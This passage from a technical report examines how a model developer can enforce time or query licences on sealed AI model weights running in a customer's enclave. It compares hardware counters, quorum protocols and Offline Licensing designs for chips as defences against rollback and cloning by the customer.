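Intel also mentions that some cloud companies use the counters in a trusted platform module (TPM), the security chip that some enclaves use as a clock. Another possible source of counters is the replay-protected memory block (RPMB), a small area of certain flash-memory chips. The chip accepts a write to this area only if the sender authenticates it with a secret key, and the chip counts these writes.

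*CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) compares the three kinds of hardware counter. The last column of this table, calculated from the paper's figures, shows how long each counter would last if a program incremented it continuously.

| Counter | Time to raise | Time to read | Increases before it wears out or runs out | Life at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's SGX service | 80–250 ms | 60–140 ms | 1.05 million | 1 to 3 days |
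| TPM | about 25 ms | about 15 ms | 300,000 to 1.4 million | 2 to 10 hours |
| RPMB | about 20 ms | 3.8 ms | about 4.3 billion | 2.7 years |

TPM speeds vary, and Gregor and colleagues cite a slower rate of about 10 increases a second. Even the shortest-lived TPM in the table could handle the 2,160 increases of a 90-day licence more than a hundred times over. RPMB is more attractive if the developer wants to count every query, since a million increases would use less than 0.03% of its range.

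CRISP protects the files of ordinary programs, and it shows how an enclave can cover many saves with one increment of a slow counter. It reports each save as complete before raising the counter, gathers more saves, and then raises the counter once for the whole batch. In a disk-heavy test, a batch contained 206 saves on average. The host can roll back any save in an unfinished batch, and with an RPMB counter this exposure lasts up to 40 milliseconds.

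To close that gap, a program can have CRISP wait for the counter to catch up before the program sends anything out. If a sealed model waited before releasing each answer, a rollback would gain the bank nothing that it couldn't get from an ordinary crash. Hartono and colleagues found that in a fast web service with 32 threads, average response time rose by 4% when 1% of requests waited, and by 65% when 20% did. Waiting on 20% of saves had a negligible effect on a service that issued certificates and wrote to disk less often. A language model is more like the certificate service, because a delay of tens of milliseconds is small next to the seconds it takes to write an answer.

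These tests simulated the RPMB counter from its published speed, so they don't show how a real device would behave. CRISP also doesn't solve the crash problem. If a program stops between writing its record and raising the counter, it can't restart with its existing files. The operator has to restore the correct state or delete the files and start over with a new counter. A company with a second copy of its database can start over, but if a licensing enclave allowed that, every crash would give the bank a fresh licence.

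### Why the enclave must know its TPM

An SGX enclave can't contact a TPM directly. Intel advises developers to have the enclave call an ordinary program outside it, which queries the TPM and passes back the result. In the licensing case, the bank controls that program. If the enclave accepted the program's result unchecked, the bank could restore the day-10 record and have the program return a counter value of 10.

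The TPM therefore has to authenticate its reply with a key that the bank doesn't have. The reply should also repeat a fresh random number from the enclave, as in a lease renewal, so that the bank can't replay an old reading. The confirmation that the counter has risen needs the same protection. If the bank could fake it, the enclave would release an answer and write record 41 while the real counter stayed at 40, and the enclave would still accept record 40 after a restart.

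Authentication proves only that some genuine TPM has a counter at 10. The bank can't lower the counter in its own TPM, but it can buy another TPM, create a counter there, and raise it to 10. It might also be able to do this with a second counter in the same TPM. The enclave therefore has to store the TPM's public key and the counter's identity in its sealed record at activation, and accept replies only from that pair. Hartono and colleagues detect a replaced counter device the same way, by tying the device to a key when they first set it up.

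The developer has to check the TPM during activation, while the bank is still connected, by requiring a manufacturer's certificate for the TPM's key. Otherwise, the bank could offer the enclave a TPM written in software. RPMB needs similar care because the enclave and the flash chip share a single secret key, which someone programs into the chip once. If the bank programs the key, it can forge every reply from the chip. The developer could program the key before shipping the device, or have the enclave generate it, but Hartono and colleagues assume that this step is secure.

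Binding makes the licence depend on one piece of hardware. If a motherboard failure destroys the bank's TPM, the enclave will reject any replacement, and the developer will have to issue a new licence. Clearing the TPM during routine maintenance might cause the same problem.

### Virtual TPMs

Sealed language models usually run in confidential virtual machines, which often have a virtual TPM, a program that emulates the physical chip. It accepts the same commands, including those for counters, so software written for a physical TPM works unchanged. How far the developer can trust the counter depends on where the virtual TPM runs and saves its data.

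If the bank's hypervisor runs the virtual TPM, the bank can set the counter to any value. If the virtual TPM runs inside a TEE, the bank can't alter it while it runs, but the virtual TPM still has to save its counter before the machine shuts down. If it saves the counter in an encrypted file on the bank's disk, the bank can restore an older copy and roll back the counter along with everything else, which is the same problem the virtual TPM was meant to solve for the enclave.

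A cloud customer may accept a virtual TPM because the cloud company stores the TPM's data and has no reason to help the customer cheat a model developer. When the bank runs its own servers, the bank stores that data instead. A virtual TPM there can protect a licence only if it stores its latest state in a physical chip or on a machine the bank doesn't control.

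## Can other machines remember the latest state instead?

The model's enclave can also store the number of its latest licence record in the protected memory of enclaves on several other machines. After a restart, it retrieves the number from them to identify the current record. The bank then gains nothing by restoring an older copy of the model machine's disk, because the other machines still have the newer number.

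If only one helper stored the number, it would be lost if that machine crashed. The protocols therefore use a group of machines and act only on replies from a quorum, a minimum number of members chosen so that any two quorums overlap. In a group of three, a quorum is two, so whichever two members reply after a restart, at least one of them also confirmed the latest save.

Ordinary memory is faster to write to than a hardware counter and doesn't wear out. But a power cut erases it, so the machines keep the number only while enough of them stay powered on.

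### ROTE: a counter held by a group

Matetic and colleagues built ROTE on this idea. A group of enclaves on different machines store one another's counters. Only the enclave that owns a counter can change it, but any member of the group can report its value. At set-up, the members have to attest to one another and agree on who belongs to the group. Otherwise, the bank could answer the enclave's requests with a program of its own.

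Suppose the bank's latest licence record is number 40, and machines A, B and C hold the counter. Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman (2025), in *TEE Is Not a Healer*, describe ROTE's update as two rounds of messages. Saving record 41 would go like this:

1. The model's enclave sends the number 41 to every member.
2. Each member that receives it stores it in memory and confirms. The enclave waits for confirmations from a quorum.
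3. The enclave asks the members of that same quorum to send the number back.
4. If they all return 41, the enclave seals record 41, writes it to the disk, and releases the answer.

After a restart, the enclave collects the number from a quorum, takes the highest, and compares it with the number in the record on its disk. *Chimera* lists ROTE among the systems that raise the counter before saving the record. A power cut between the two steps therefore locks out an honest bank, as it does with a hardware counter.

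Keshavarzi and colleagues show what can go wrong without the second round of messages. Suppose C receives the number 41 first, stores it and confirms. C then restarts, loses its memory, and requests the current number from A and B. The message about 41 hasn't reached either of them yet, so both reply 40, and C adopts 40. Now the message reaches B, which stores 41 and confirms.

The enclave has two confirmations out of three and releases its answer, but only B still has the number 41. If the enclave later restarts and receives replies only from A and C, both will return 40, and the enclave will accept record 40 as the latest. The bank controls the network and can restart C at will, so it could arrange this sequence. ROTE's second round detects the problem, because C returns 40 when the enclave requests the number back.

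Keshavarzi and colleagues conclude that ROTE is safe but may get stuck, because the same members have to be available twice in a row. If C drops off the network between the rounds, the enclave can't finish the update with A's help instead. For a sealed model, an unreliable network can therefore stall the bank's queries but can't extend its licence.

Two rounds of messages are fast enough for enforcing a licence. *Chimera* reports tests of a database log protected by a two-round counter of this kind, on a local network with round trips of under a millisecond and on an emulated long-distance network with round trips of about 40 milliseconds. At those speeds, the messages for one update would take less than about 2 milliseconds on the local network and about 80 milliseconds on the long-distance one. Either delay would barely slow an enclave that records its use in blocks of 1,000 queries.

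### How many members the group needs

The size of such a group depends on how many members can fail in each of two ways. Let u be the number that may be unreachable at any moment, and f the number that may report an old value because someone has rolled them back. In a group of n members, the enclave can count on only n − u replies, so the quorum q is n − u.

The quorum that confirmed the latest save and the quorum that replies after a restart have at least 2q − n members in common. Up to f of those may have been rolled back, and at least one more must still have the current number:

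2q − n ≥ f + 1

Substituting n − u for q gives the size of the group:

n ≥ 2u + f + 1

The smallest such group has a quorum of u + f + 1.

If one member may be unreachable and another may be rolled back, the group needs four members and a quorum of three. Suppose A, B and C confirm number 41 while D is offline. The bank then rolls A back to 40, and C loses its connection. After a restart, the enclave receives 40 from A, 41 from B and 40 from D, and correctly takes 41 as the latest. A group of three with a quorum of two could fail. If A and B confirmed 41 and the bank then rolled A back while B was offline, the enclave would receive 40 from both A and C.

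Keshavarzi and colleagues prove a more general limit. They count k faulty members in total, of which r may roll back, and b healthy members that may crash and come back. The group then needs at least

n ≥ 2k + min(b, r) + 1

members. If b is at least as large as r, this has the same form as the formula above. If fewer healthy members restart, the group can be smaller, because a restarted member can accept new values but never again report what the current value is. With k = 2 and r = 2, for example, the group needs seven members if two or more healthy ones may restart, but six if only one may. The limit applies to enclaves that still run their program correctly. It makes no allowance for an attacker who has broken into a TEE.

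### TEE-REX: recovering without disks or counters

Having members permanently stop reporting the current value after a restart works only in the short term, because every machine restarts eventually. Keshavarzi and colleagues designed TEE-REX, a protocol that lets restarted members return to full service without reading anything from a disk or a hardware counter.

Each member has a restart number, which rises by one every time it restarts. The member can't remember this number itself, so it stores the number with the others:

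1. The restarted member marks its own copy of the data as out of date and stops answering questions about it.
2. It asks the other members for its last restart number and adds one.
3. It stores the new number with enough of them to survive further crashes, first provisionally and then as its current number.
4. It asks for the latest data and includes its new restart number in the request.
5. It adopts the newest data it receives and returns to service.

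This prevents the race between C's restart and the number 41. C's confirmation includes its old restart number, say 1. When C restarts and asks B for the latest data, its request includes the new restart number, 2, which B records. B later confirms 41 and reports in the same message that C is on restart 2. The model's enclave can then detect that C confirmed before restarting, so it discards that confirmation and asks C again. The enclave doesn't need the same quorum twice.

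When nothing fails, a read or write takes two round trips. The group needs at least d + c + 1 members, where d is the number that fail for good or never stop crashing, and c is the number that crash at least once. In a group of five, one machine can fail permanently and two more can restart together (d = 1, c = 3), provided the other two stay on. All five can restart if the restarts are separated by at least 12 times the longest message delay. On a local network, that is a fraction of a second, so administrators could update the machines one after another.

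TEE-REX stores a value as well as a number. A licence record is only a few numbers long, so the group could hold the whole record, and an honest bank would no longer lose its licence when a disk fails. These are mathematical results, not measurements of a running system. Keshavarzi and colleagues also found errors in two published protocols for recovering data in this way, one of which resembles the race described above.

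### Ledgers and replacement members

Nimble, a rollback defence for cloud services, keeps an append-only ledger instead of a bare counter. Programs can add entries to it but can't change or remove old ones. According to *Chimera*, Nimble uses a consensus protocol, which makes a group of machines agree on one sequence of entries. If each entry contained a hash of a licence record, the last entry would identify the current record.

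A ledger that must outlast its machines needs a way to replace them, but a careless replacement would undo the protection. Suppose the developer retires a group of three and appoints three new members while the old ones keep running. The bank could start two clones of the model's enclave and connect one to each group. Each group's history would be consistent but would omit the queries the other clone had answered. A safe handover must therefore stop the old group from accepting entries before the new group begins, and the new group must start from the old group's last entry.

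The group also needs a way to decide who may join. *Autonomous Membership Service for Enclave Applications* (2019) describes the simplest arrangement, a directory server that lists active members and expels any that appear faulty. A new member can't do anything until the server approves it. The whole group depends on this server, so the obvious next step is to replicate it as well, but then the directory's own membership has to be managed too.

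Attestation doesn't settle who may join, because it proves which program a machine runs, not who owns the machine. Without a fixed list of members, the bank could start 20 genuine copies of the member program and outvote everyone else, which is called a Sybil attack. For leases that allow only one running instance, Fernandez and colleagues require the service granting them to resist both Sybil attacks and rollbacks. For a sealed model, the developer could fix the list by writing the approved members' public keys into the signed licence.

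Replacing members also takes time when they hold a lot of data. *Chimera* reports a test with 21 machines and five gigabytes of log entries, in which a machine that rejoined as a new member needed 117 seconds to copy everything. A licence ledger would be a tiny fraction of that size, so the delay wouldn't matter to the bank.

### Protecting more than a few numbers

*Chimera* is a recovery system for groups of 2f + 1 machines that maintain a shared log, of which at most f may fail at once. The log is large, but every entry exists on several machines, so a restarted machine can rebuild its log from the others. Each machine also has a few private facts, such as how it voted in the latest leader election. No other machine can reliably reconstruct these, so a counter protects them. In the 21-machine test, a restarted machine took 6.4 seconds to return to service, compared with 6.2 seconds for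 a version without rollback protection.

*Chimera* also handles a power cut between raising a counter and saving a record. The machine numbers its elections and raises the counter once for each new election, so the counter always equals the election number. If the saved record is behind when the machine restarts, the machine takes the election number from the counter and gives up its vote in that election, so it doesn't have to determine whether a crash or an attack caused the mismatch.

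A licence could use the same method if the counter recorded how many 1,000-query blocks had been used. If the saved record were old or missing, the enclave could take the total from the counter and continue. An honest bank would lose at most one block instead of its whole licence. The enclave would have to store the weights key separately from the record, because an outdated record would no longer stop the model.

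Rollbaccine, the system by Chu and colleagues, protects the whole disk without requiring changes to programs. It sits between the file system and the disk, intercepts every write, and sends a copy to a backup machine. If someone rolls back the disk, Rollbaccine restores the lost data from the backup.

Rollbaccine doesn't wait for the backup on every write, because that would be slow. It waits only for the writes that file systems already mark as having to survive a crash, and copies the rest in the background. In most of the tests, which included a database and a web server, it reduced speed by at most 19%. In a mail-server test that forced data to disk very often, throughput overhead was 71% and latency was 2.7 times as high. On write-heavy workloads, Rollbaccine was 208 times as fast as Nimble, which also requires developers to change their programs to specify which data needs protection.

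That speed would make little difference to a licence that saves a few numbers an hour. Rollbaccine helps the bank because it restores the current state instead of only detecting that it is missing. Chu and colleagues point out that Rollbaccine can't correct a program that relies on the host for the time, so a licence with an expiry date would still need a trustworthy clock.

### Letting the users remember

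Lightweight Collective Memory (LCM), by Brandenburger and colleagues, puts the memory in the hands of the people who use the service, without a group of helper machines. The enclave numbers every request and computes a running hash in which each value depends on the one before:

new hash = hash(old hash, request, request number, user)

Each user's software stores the number and hash from the last reply it received and sends both with its next request. The enclave compares them with its own list of what it last sent to each user. If they differ, the enclave stops.

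Suppose the enclave has answered 40 requests from the bank's clerks. Ana's last request was number 40, and Ben's was number 25. The host shuts down the enclave and restores the state it saved after request 30. Ana's next request carries the number 40, but the restored list has a lower number for her, so the enclave stops. Ben's next request carries the number 25, which matches the restored list, so the enclave answers it as request 31.

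The host can therefore keep serving Ben from the old state as long as it keeps Ana away from that state. But it can never again serve both from the same state, because their hashes have diverged and the enclave would detect the difference. Brandenburger and colleagues call this guarantee fork-linearizability, and describe it as the strongest available when users don't contact each other directly and the server has no trusted permanent memory.

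Each reply also gives the number of the latest request that a majority of users are known to have seen. If the host isolates a user, that number stops rising, so the user can tell that something may be wrong.

LCM adds little overhead. It added 45 bytes to each request and 46 to each reply. With batched requests, and without waiting for each disk write, a data store protected by LCM ran at 72% to 98% of the speed of the same SGX store without rollback protection. It was at least 96 times as fast as a version that waited 60 milliseconds per request to imitate one of Intel's counters.

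*HarborMaster*, by Mishra, Thomas and colleagues, also compares histories, in this case to detect rollbacks in large groups of cooperating enclaves. It relies on the observation that a rollback violates causality. For example, one enclave might have a message that a second enclave sent after saving state 41. If the second enclave then restarts from state 40, the message depends on a state that is missing from its sender's history. The enclaves log such dependencies, and a separate auditing service searches the logs for contradictions. This slowed logging by 8% to 35% in AMD's confidential virtual machines. Checking the logs separately reduces overhead because the enclaves don't have to coordinate on every update.

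### When the members have different owners

These systems assume that an attacker controls only some of the machines, or none of the users. A licensing group can meet this assumption. Suppose the bank, the developer, an auditing firm and another of the developer's customers each run one member, with a quorum of three. The bank can roll back its own member or switch it off, but it can't lower the number that the other three have in memory.

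ROTE, Nimble and TEE-REX would all stop the bank from reusing an old licence record in this arrangement. Chimera would too, as long as no more than f of the owners cheated or went offline at once. Rollbaccine would work if the backup machine belonged to someone other than the bank, and HarborMaster would work if someone other than the bank ran the auditing service.

LCM would work if some of the model's users belonged to other organisations and the bank had to keep serving them. If the bank restored an old state, the next request from an outside user with a newer number would stop the enclave. However, Brandenburger and colleagues assume that users follow the protocol and want to detect cheating. That is less certain here, because users who get free queries out of a rollback have little reason to report it.

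The same doubt applies to the other customer in the group. Separate ownership helps only if the owners have different interests, and both customers gain if licences last longer. If the bank and the other customer agreed to roll back their members, f would be two, and the group would need five members and a quorum of four to tolerate one unreachable machine. The developer would do better to choose members that have nothing to gain from the model, such as auditors or its own servers in different places.

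The bank can also clone its own member by starting two copies and showing each a different history. *Chimera* excludes this attack from its threat model and suggests preventing it with a TPM, which works only if the developer can trust the TPM.

### When the bank owns every member

A bank that wants its model to work without outside connections might offer to run all the members itself, say on five servers in its own data centre. It can then switch off all five at once. Every protocol above then either loses its protection or permanently stops working, because each relies on some member still having the latest state after the attack.

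Adding servers doesn't help if the bank can roll back all of them. In that case k equals n, and the limit proved by Keshavarzi and colleagues would require n to be larger than 2n, which is impossible. *Chimera* states that if more than f machines fail together, a recovering leader can't collect enough replies to rebuild its log, and that an attacker who controls more than f machines can break the system.

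If the members keep the number only in memory, restarting all of them erases it. In TEE-REX, each restarted member waits for data from members that haven't restarted, and with none left, they all wait forever. The bank gains no extra use, so the developer is safe. But an ordinary power failure in the data centre would have the same effect, and an honest bank would lose its model until the developer set up the group again.

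The enclaves also need a way to distinguish a restart from a first start. A new group has to begin with an empty record and no other source for the latest state, but a restart also leaves a member's memory blank. If the program let any blank group begin at zero, the bank could reset its licence by cutting the power. The developer therefore has to authorise the first start with a message that works only once, for instance because it contains random numbers that the members have just generated and hold only in memory.

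Each member could instead save the number to its own disk and reload it after a power cut, so an honest bank wouldn't lose it. But a dishonest bank could copy all five disks on day 10 and restore them on day 80. All five members would then treat the day-10 record as the latest.

The remaining option is to give the members hardware counters. Fernandez and colleagues built their trusted store this way, with enclaves on three small computers and external monotonic counters to protect the saved data. The group would then add little security for the bank's licence, because if the bank's machines have counters the developer can trust, the model's enclave can use one directly. The group would still help an honest bank survive the loss of a single machine.

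| System | Members have independent owners | The bank owns every member and restarts them all |
|---|---|---|
| ROTE | Other owners' machines keep the current number | No machine has the number in memory |
| Nimble | Other owners' machines keep the last ledger entry | No machine has the last entry in memory |
| TEE-REX | A restarted member recovers from the others | Every member waits for the others, and the group never resumes |
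| *Chimera* | Works if at most f of 2f + 1 machines fail | More than f machines fail at once |
| Rollbaccine | The backup restores the current disk | The bank can roll back the backup too |
| LCM | A user with a newer number exposes the rollback | The bank can restore the users' saved numbers too |
| HarborMaster | An outside auditing service finds the contradiction | The bank can restore old logs along with everything else |

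The rollback in the LCM row doesn't require a power cut. The users' software saves its number and hash to disk so that it can recover from a crash. If all the users are bank employees on bank computers, the administrator can restore their files to day 10 along with the enclave's record, and every number will match.

### Why outside witnesses need a connection

The developer can repair a bank-owned group by adding witnesses, which are members that the bank can't restart or roll back. If the bank owns m members, then f = m, and the earlier formulas give a quorum of u + m + 1. At most m of those replies can come from the bank's machines, so the enclave must reach at least u + 1 witnesses.

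The number of outside replies needed, u + 1, is at least one even if the group tolerates no unreachable members. So the enclave can't complete a save, or confirm its latest record after a restart, without reaching at least one machine outside the bank's control. Adding machines inside the bank raises both n and the quorum but leaves the number of outside replies unchanged. The bank's own members add nothing to the developer's security, so the developer might as well leave them out.

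Placing a witness in the bank's building doesn't avoid this. The developer could own the machine and lock its case, but the bank would still control its power supply. To keep the latest state through a power cut, the witness would need protected permanent memory, which is in effect a hardware counter in a separate box.

A connected bank can use outside witnesses, but renewing a lease with the developer's key broker is simpler. The broker could store the number of the latest licence record in the same database as the licence. Witnesses are worthwhile if the bank doesn't want its model to depend on one company's server. With three outside witnesses and a quorum of two, any one of them can fail without stopping the model, and no single one can switch it off.

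If the enclave records its use in blocks of 1,000 queries, it has to contact the witnesses only once per block. But if the machine restarts partway through a block, the enclave must contact them again before it can answer more queries. A bank with no connection then can't use the model, even if it has queries left.

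## Can a licence count use instead of time?

The developer can cap how much the bank uses the model instead of how long the bank keeps it. The cap might be a number of queries, tokens or processor clock cycles. The enclave runs the model, so it can count this use itself without needing the date.

Counting use makes most attacks on the clock pointless. If the bank freezes the enclave for a week, the count stops, but the model can't run either. Setting the date back doesn't change the count. If the licence caps processor cycles, slowing the processor only spreads the same work over more days.

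The enclave still has to keep the count across restarts. *One-Time Programs made Practical* (2019) covers the smallest quota, a program that its recipient may run only once. The program sets a flag after it runs. A recipient who can copy the flag and the program's keys before the run can restore them afterwards and run it again. According to the paper, Intel's monotonic counters are enough to prevent this on SGX, but TXT, an older Intel technology that runs one program alone on the machine, is preferable because SGX has security flaws. Intel no longer offers the monotonic counters on Linux.

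### Offline Licensing for AI chips

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives a detailed design for a metered licence. The design is a simple version of an earlier proposal called Offline Licensing. Under this scheme, an AI chip can compute only if it has an unused licence from a regulator. Smuggled chips would soon stop working, and the regulator could stop other chips by issuing no more licences for them.

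Each licence is a small file that the regulator signs. It contains the number of clock cycles allowed, the identity of the chip it is for, and a licence number. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under eight days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

When the chip starts, it first verifies its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. It then follows these steps:

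1. It looks in its permanent memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and that the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example). It also checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
3. It records the licence number in secure memory, then adds the allowance to a meter.
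4. It lowers the meter as clock cycles pass. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and returns to step 1.

Because licence numbers only go up, the chip needs to store just the highest one. The two actions in step 3 are ordered so that if the power fails between them, the owner loses a licence but can't use it twice.

The chip loses any unused part of a licence when it powers off. Petrie accepts this because saving the remainder would require non-volatile memory that the chip can rewrite but the owner can't. An owner who restarts the chip after using half of a licence therefore loses the other half.

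### What the chip has to remember

The design assumes that the chip runs only firmware signed by its manufacturer. It also assumes that secure memory stores a minimum firmware version that can only increase, so the owner can't roll back to firmware that predates the licensing scheme.

Petrie infers from NVIDIA's public documentation that the H100 has these features, but the documentation doesn't show how much secure memory is free.

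Ordinary flash memory can't store the licence number securely, because the owner could restore an old copy, even a signed one. Petrie suggests spare eFuses, tiny links that the chip can burn but nobody can restore. A chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burned one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a five-year life would need licences that lasted about 18 days.

A chip with no secure memory to spare can instead request a new licence each time it starts. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a chip design that works this way. Thousands of small security circuits each control something the chip needs, such as data routing. Each circuit's allowance is zero at power-on, and the circuit accepts only a licence signed for a random number it has just generated. As in a lease renewal, this rules out old licences, so the circuit doesn't need to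 keep a record of the ones it has used. However, the owner has to contact the authoriser after every restart.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) assessed Offline Licensing in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, after a workshop of security, machine-learning and policy researchers. Petrie is a co-author, so this isn't an independent review. They describe research on licensing AI hardware as being at an early stage, and they leave open whether existing secure-boot technology can protect such licensing from tampering. They also note that users can reset the performance counters on today's AI chips, so a licence would need separate, secure meters.

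Their summary of the rule against reuse gets a small but important detail wrong. It says the chip rejects any licence number lower than the latest one, which, taken literally, would let an owner reload the latest licence after every restart. The chip should accept only a number strictly higher than the latest, as in Petrie's version.

O'Gara and colleagues also consider how a chip could keep a running total through a power cut. Writing every change to flash would be slow and wear out the memory. The chip could instead write the total once an hour and use a capacitor to power one last write when the electricity fails. But an owner who disabled the capacitor could erase up to an hour of use with each power cut. They also suggest rounding the total up at each start, which doesn't need a capacitor. If the chip saves its total hourly and adds a full hour at every start, the owner never gains anything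 by cutting the power.

### Licensing one model instead of a chip

Offline Licensing switches off the whole chip, whatever it is running. A bank with a valid licence could run the developer's model, a rival's model or a weather forecast on the chip, and would lose all three when the allowance ran out. The developer of a sealed model wants to stop only that model, without affecting the bank's other computing.

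The signed file and the rising licence numbers carry over to this case, but much else changes.

| | Offline Licensing | Licence for one sealed model |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Regulator | Developer |
| What the licence names | A chip | A set of weights, an enclave program and a machine |
| What checks the licence | Signed firmware | The measured enclave program |
| Unit | Clock cycles | Queries or tokens |
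| Permanent memory | Fuses or secure memory on the chip | A TPM or flash chip outside the enclave |
| When the allowance runs out | The chip halts | The enclave wipes the key and the weights |

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long the chip has been in use. They suit a model less well, because an idle model would use up its allowance between queries. The enclave would also need a meter that the bank couldn't tamper with. The processor's timestamp counter wouldn't work, because it ticks at a fixed rate and so measures time, which brings back the problems of clocks.

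The serving program can count queries and tokens as it handles them, so neither needs a hardware meter. Tokens are usually the better unit, because under a cap on queries the bank could put a hundred questions into one long query.

The weak point of a model licence that counts use is the memory that stores the count. An AI chip can record use by burning its own fuses, but the enclave has to rely on a separate device and check that it is the same device each time.

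### MLCapsule's query counter

*MLCapsule* proposed a query quota for a single model in 2018. The provider gives the SGX enclave a maximum number of queries at set-up. The enclave counts the queries it answers and returns an error once the count reaches the maximum. It doesn't need to contact the provider again.

The enclave keeps the query counter in the sealed data on the customer's disk, so the customer can reset the count by restoring an old copy. *MLCapsule* acknowledges that SGX is open to rollback but leaves the harder problem of preventing it to other work, referring readers to hardware counters and distributed protocols. Its formal proof covers the secrecy of the weights but not the quota. In its tests, which didn't include a rollback defence, two image-recognition networks took 1.6 and 2.2 times as long as they did outside SGX.

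It also describes an alternative without the counter, in which the customer sends the provider a hash of each query and the enclave answers only if the provider has signed that hash. Each signature works for one query, so restoring the disk only lets the customer repeat a query that was already signed. The provider sees only the hash, but it could guess a short or predictable query and check the guess against the hash unless the customer mixed in a random value. The bank would need the developer's signature for every new query, so a disconnected site would lose the main advantage of a quota.

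### Reserving queries in blocks

Suppose the bank's model answers 50 queries a second around the clock, or 388.8 million over 90 days. Gregor and colleagues achieved about 13 increments a second on Intel's counter, so the counter could record only about one query in four.

If the enclave instead reserves queries in blocks of 1,000, the method that made slow counters workable earlier, it needs only one write every 20 seconds. The bank loses at most one block, or 20 seconds of use, in a crash. Even with a crash every day, the bank would lose no more than 90,000 queries in 90 days, or 0.023% of its quota.

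*RouTEE* (2020), a design for routing payments through an SGX enclave, suggests batching for the same reason. *Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026), an individual's draft that has not been adopted as an internet standard, extends the argument to AI models. Das argues that protecting a quota from rollback doesn't require a permanent write for every token, as long as no crash or restored snapshot can bring back permission that the customer has already used. Blocks meet this condition because the enclave counts every reserved query as used, answered or not.

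One write every 20 seconds is 388,800 writes over 90 days. The next table compares this total with the counter lifetimes that Hartono and colleagues list, and shows the effect of larger blocks.

| Counter | Published endurance | Share used with blocks of 1,000 | Share used with blocks of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's SGX service | 1.05 million | 37% | 3.7% |
| TPM, shortest-lived | 300,000 | 130% | 13% |
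| TPM, longest-lived | 1.4 million | 28% | 2.8% |
| RPMB | about 4.3 billion | 0.009% | 0.0009% |

With blocks of 1,000, the shortest-lived TPM would wear out around day 69. To find the smallest safe block, the developer can divide the quota by the counter's endurance:

smallest block = 388.8 million / 300,000 = 1,296 queries

In practice, the developer should choose a much larger block, because other software may also write to the TPM and the bank may want to renew its licence. Blocks of 10,000 need one write every 200 seconds, and the bank loses at most 200 seconds of use in a crash, which seems a good trade-off for both sides.

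The counter can also hold the total use. If each step represents one block, the enclave stops once the counter has risen by the number of blocks in the licence. The enclave doesn't need a separate record of use on the disk, so the bank has no such record to roll back.

The shared counter also deals with clones. If the bank runs two copies of the enclave, each has to raise the counter before it uses a block, so the total is correct however many copies run. Each copy must accept only a confirmation of its own request. Otherwise, the bank could raise the counter once and show the result to both copies.

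A bank with several servers might not want them all to depend on one counter. Das suggests giving each machine a separate allowance. The developer could split the 388.8 million queries into four allowances of 97.2 million, each tied to one server's TPM. If one server fails, though, the bank can't use that server's remaining queries until the developer issues a new licence.

### What a quota doesn't limit

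A quota has no end date. If the bank sends one query a second instead of 50, its 90-day supply will last 4,500 days, or more than 12 years. If the developer revokes the licence on day 30 and the bank has disconnected, the quota limits how many more queries the bank can make, but not for how long. A bank that wants the model for occasional sensitive work could keep using it almost indefinitely.

Offline Licensing has a similar weakness. Petrie warns that chip owners could stockpile licences and use them after the regulator stops issuing more. The suggested defence is for the regulator to issue new licences only after an owner provides attested proof that it has used its earlier ones. This limits the stockpile, but an owner can still save the last batch. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a real-time clock to the chip so that a licence can have a final date. That would work, but the quota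 was meant to avoid the need for a trusted clock.

The count also doesn't show what the queries were for. A thousand letters to customers use the same quota as a thousand attempts to plan a fraud, if they are equally long. The enclave can read each query, so the developer could add a filter. *MLCapsule* tested one that looks for inputs designed to reveal how a model was built. It caught all 500 malicious images in the test and wrongly blocked none of 500 ordinary ones, adding less than a millisecond per image. But these were images of handwritten digits, and the attack was not disguised.

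A second filter in *MLCapsule* compares each query with earlier ones to detect attempts to copy the model. It added about 35 milliseconds per query for small images and about two seconds for larger ones. The filter has to store past queries, so a bank could remove the more recent queries from the filter's record by restoring an old copy of it.

Copying a model doesn't require unusual queries. Das concedes that most known cases of distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers, have relied on ordinary text output. The draft proposes a separate, stricter quota for more revealing outputs, such as 100 responses that include detailed probabilities for the model's possible words. This would make copying less efficient, but a bank with a quota of 388.8 million ordinary answers could still train a new model on all of them.

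## What happens when the recipient goes offline?

Once the bank disconnects its machine, the developer can't stop the model any earlier than the enclave's last permission would have run out anyway.

Suppose the bank unplugs the network cable on day 10 and the developer revokes the licence on day 30. No message from the developer can reach the enclave, so it gets the same queries, clock readings and files as it would if the licence were never revoked. A program that gets the same inputs behaves the same way, so the enclave either stops on the same day in both cases or keeps serving in both.

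While the recipient is offline, the model stops only when the last permission the enclave received expires. If that permission was for seven days, the model stops after seven days, whether or not the developer has revoked it sooner. Better hardware wouldn't change this. A perfect clock would enforce the seven-day limit on time, but the enclave still wouldn't receive a revocation issued in the meantime.

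### Four ways to hold the key

Whether the enclave can enforce expiry offline depends on where it keeps the weights key and how it measures time. The table compares four configurations for a bank that receives a 90-day permission and then disconnects. In all except the second, the enclave runs in a confidential virtual machine with a protected timestamp counter, so the bank can't hide a pause from the enclave while the machine is on.

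| Configuration | Does expiry hold? | Can the model restart offline? | How long can it outlive a revocation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key held only in memory | Yes | No | Until the 90 days end or the power fails |
| Sealed key, no monotonic counter or trusted clock | No | Yes | Indefinitely |
| Sealed key with a monotonic counter | For running time or queries, but not for a date | Yes | Until the allowance runs out, which may take years |
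| Sealed key with a monotonic counter and a clock that runs through power loss | Yes, including a date | Yes | Until the expiry date |

With the key only in memory, the bank has no saved state to roll back, and any copies it makes of its disk contain only encrypted weights. But any restart while offline, even for a firmware update, stops the service until the bank reaches the key broker again. Power and network connections also tend to fail together, so the bank may well need a new key when it can't get one.

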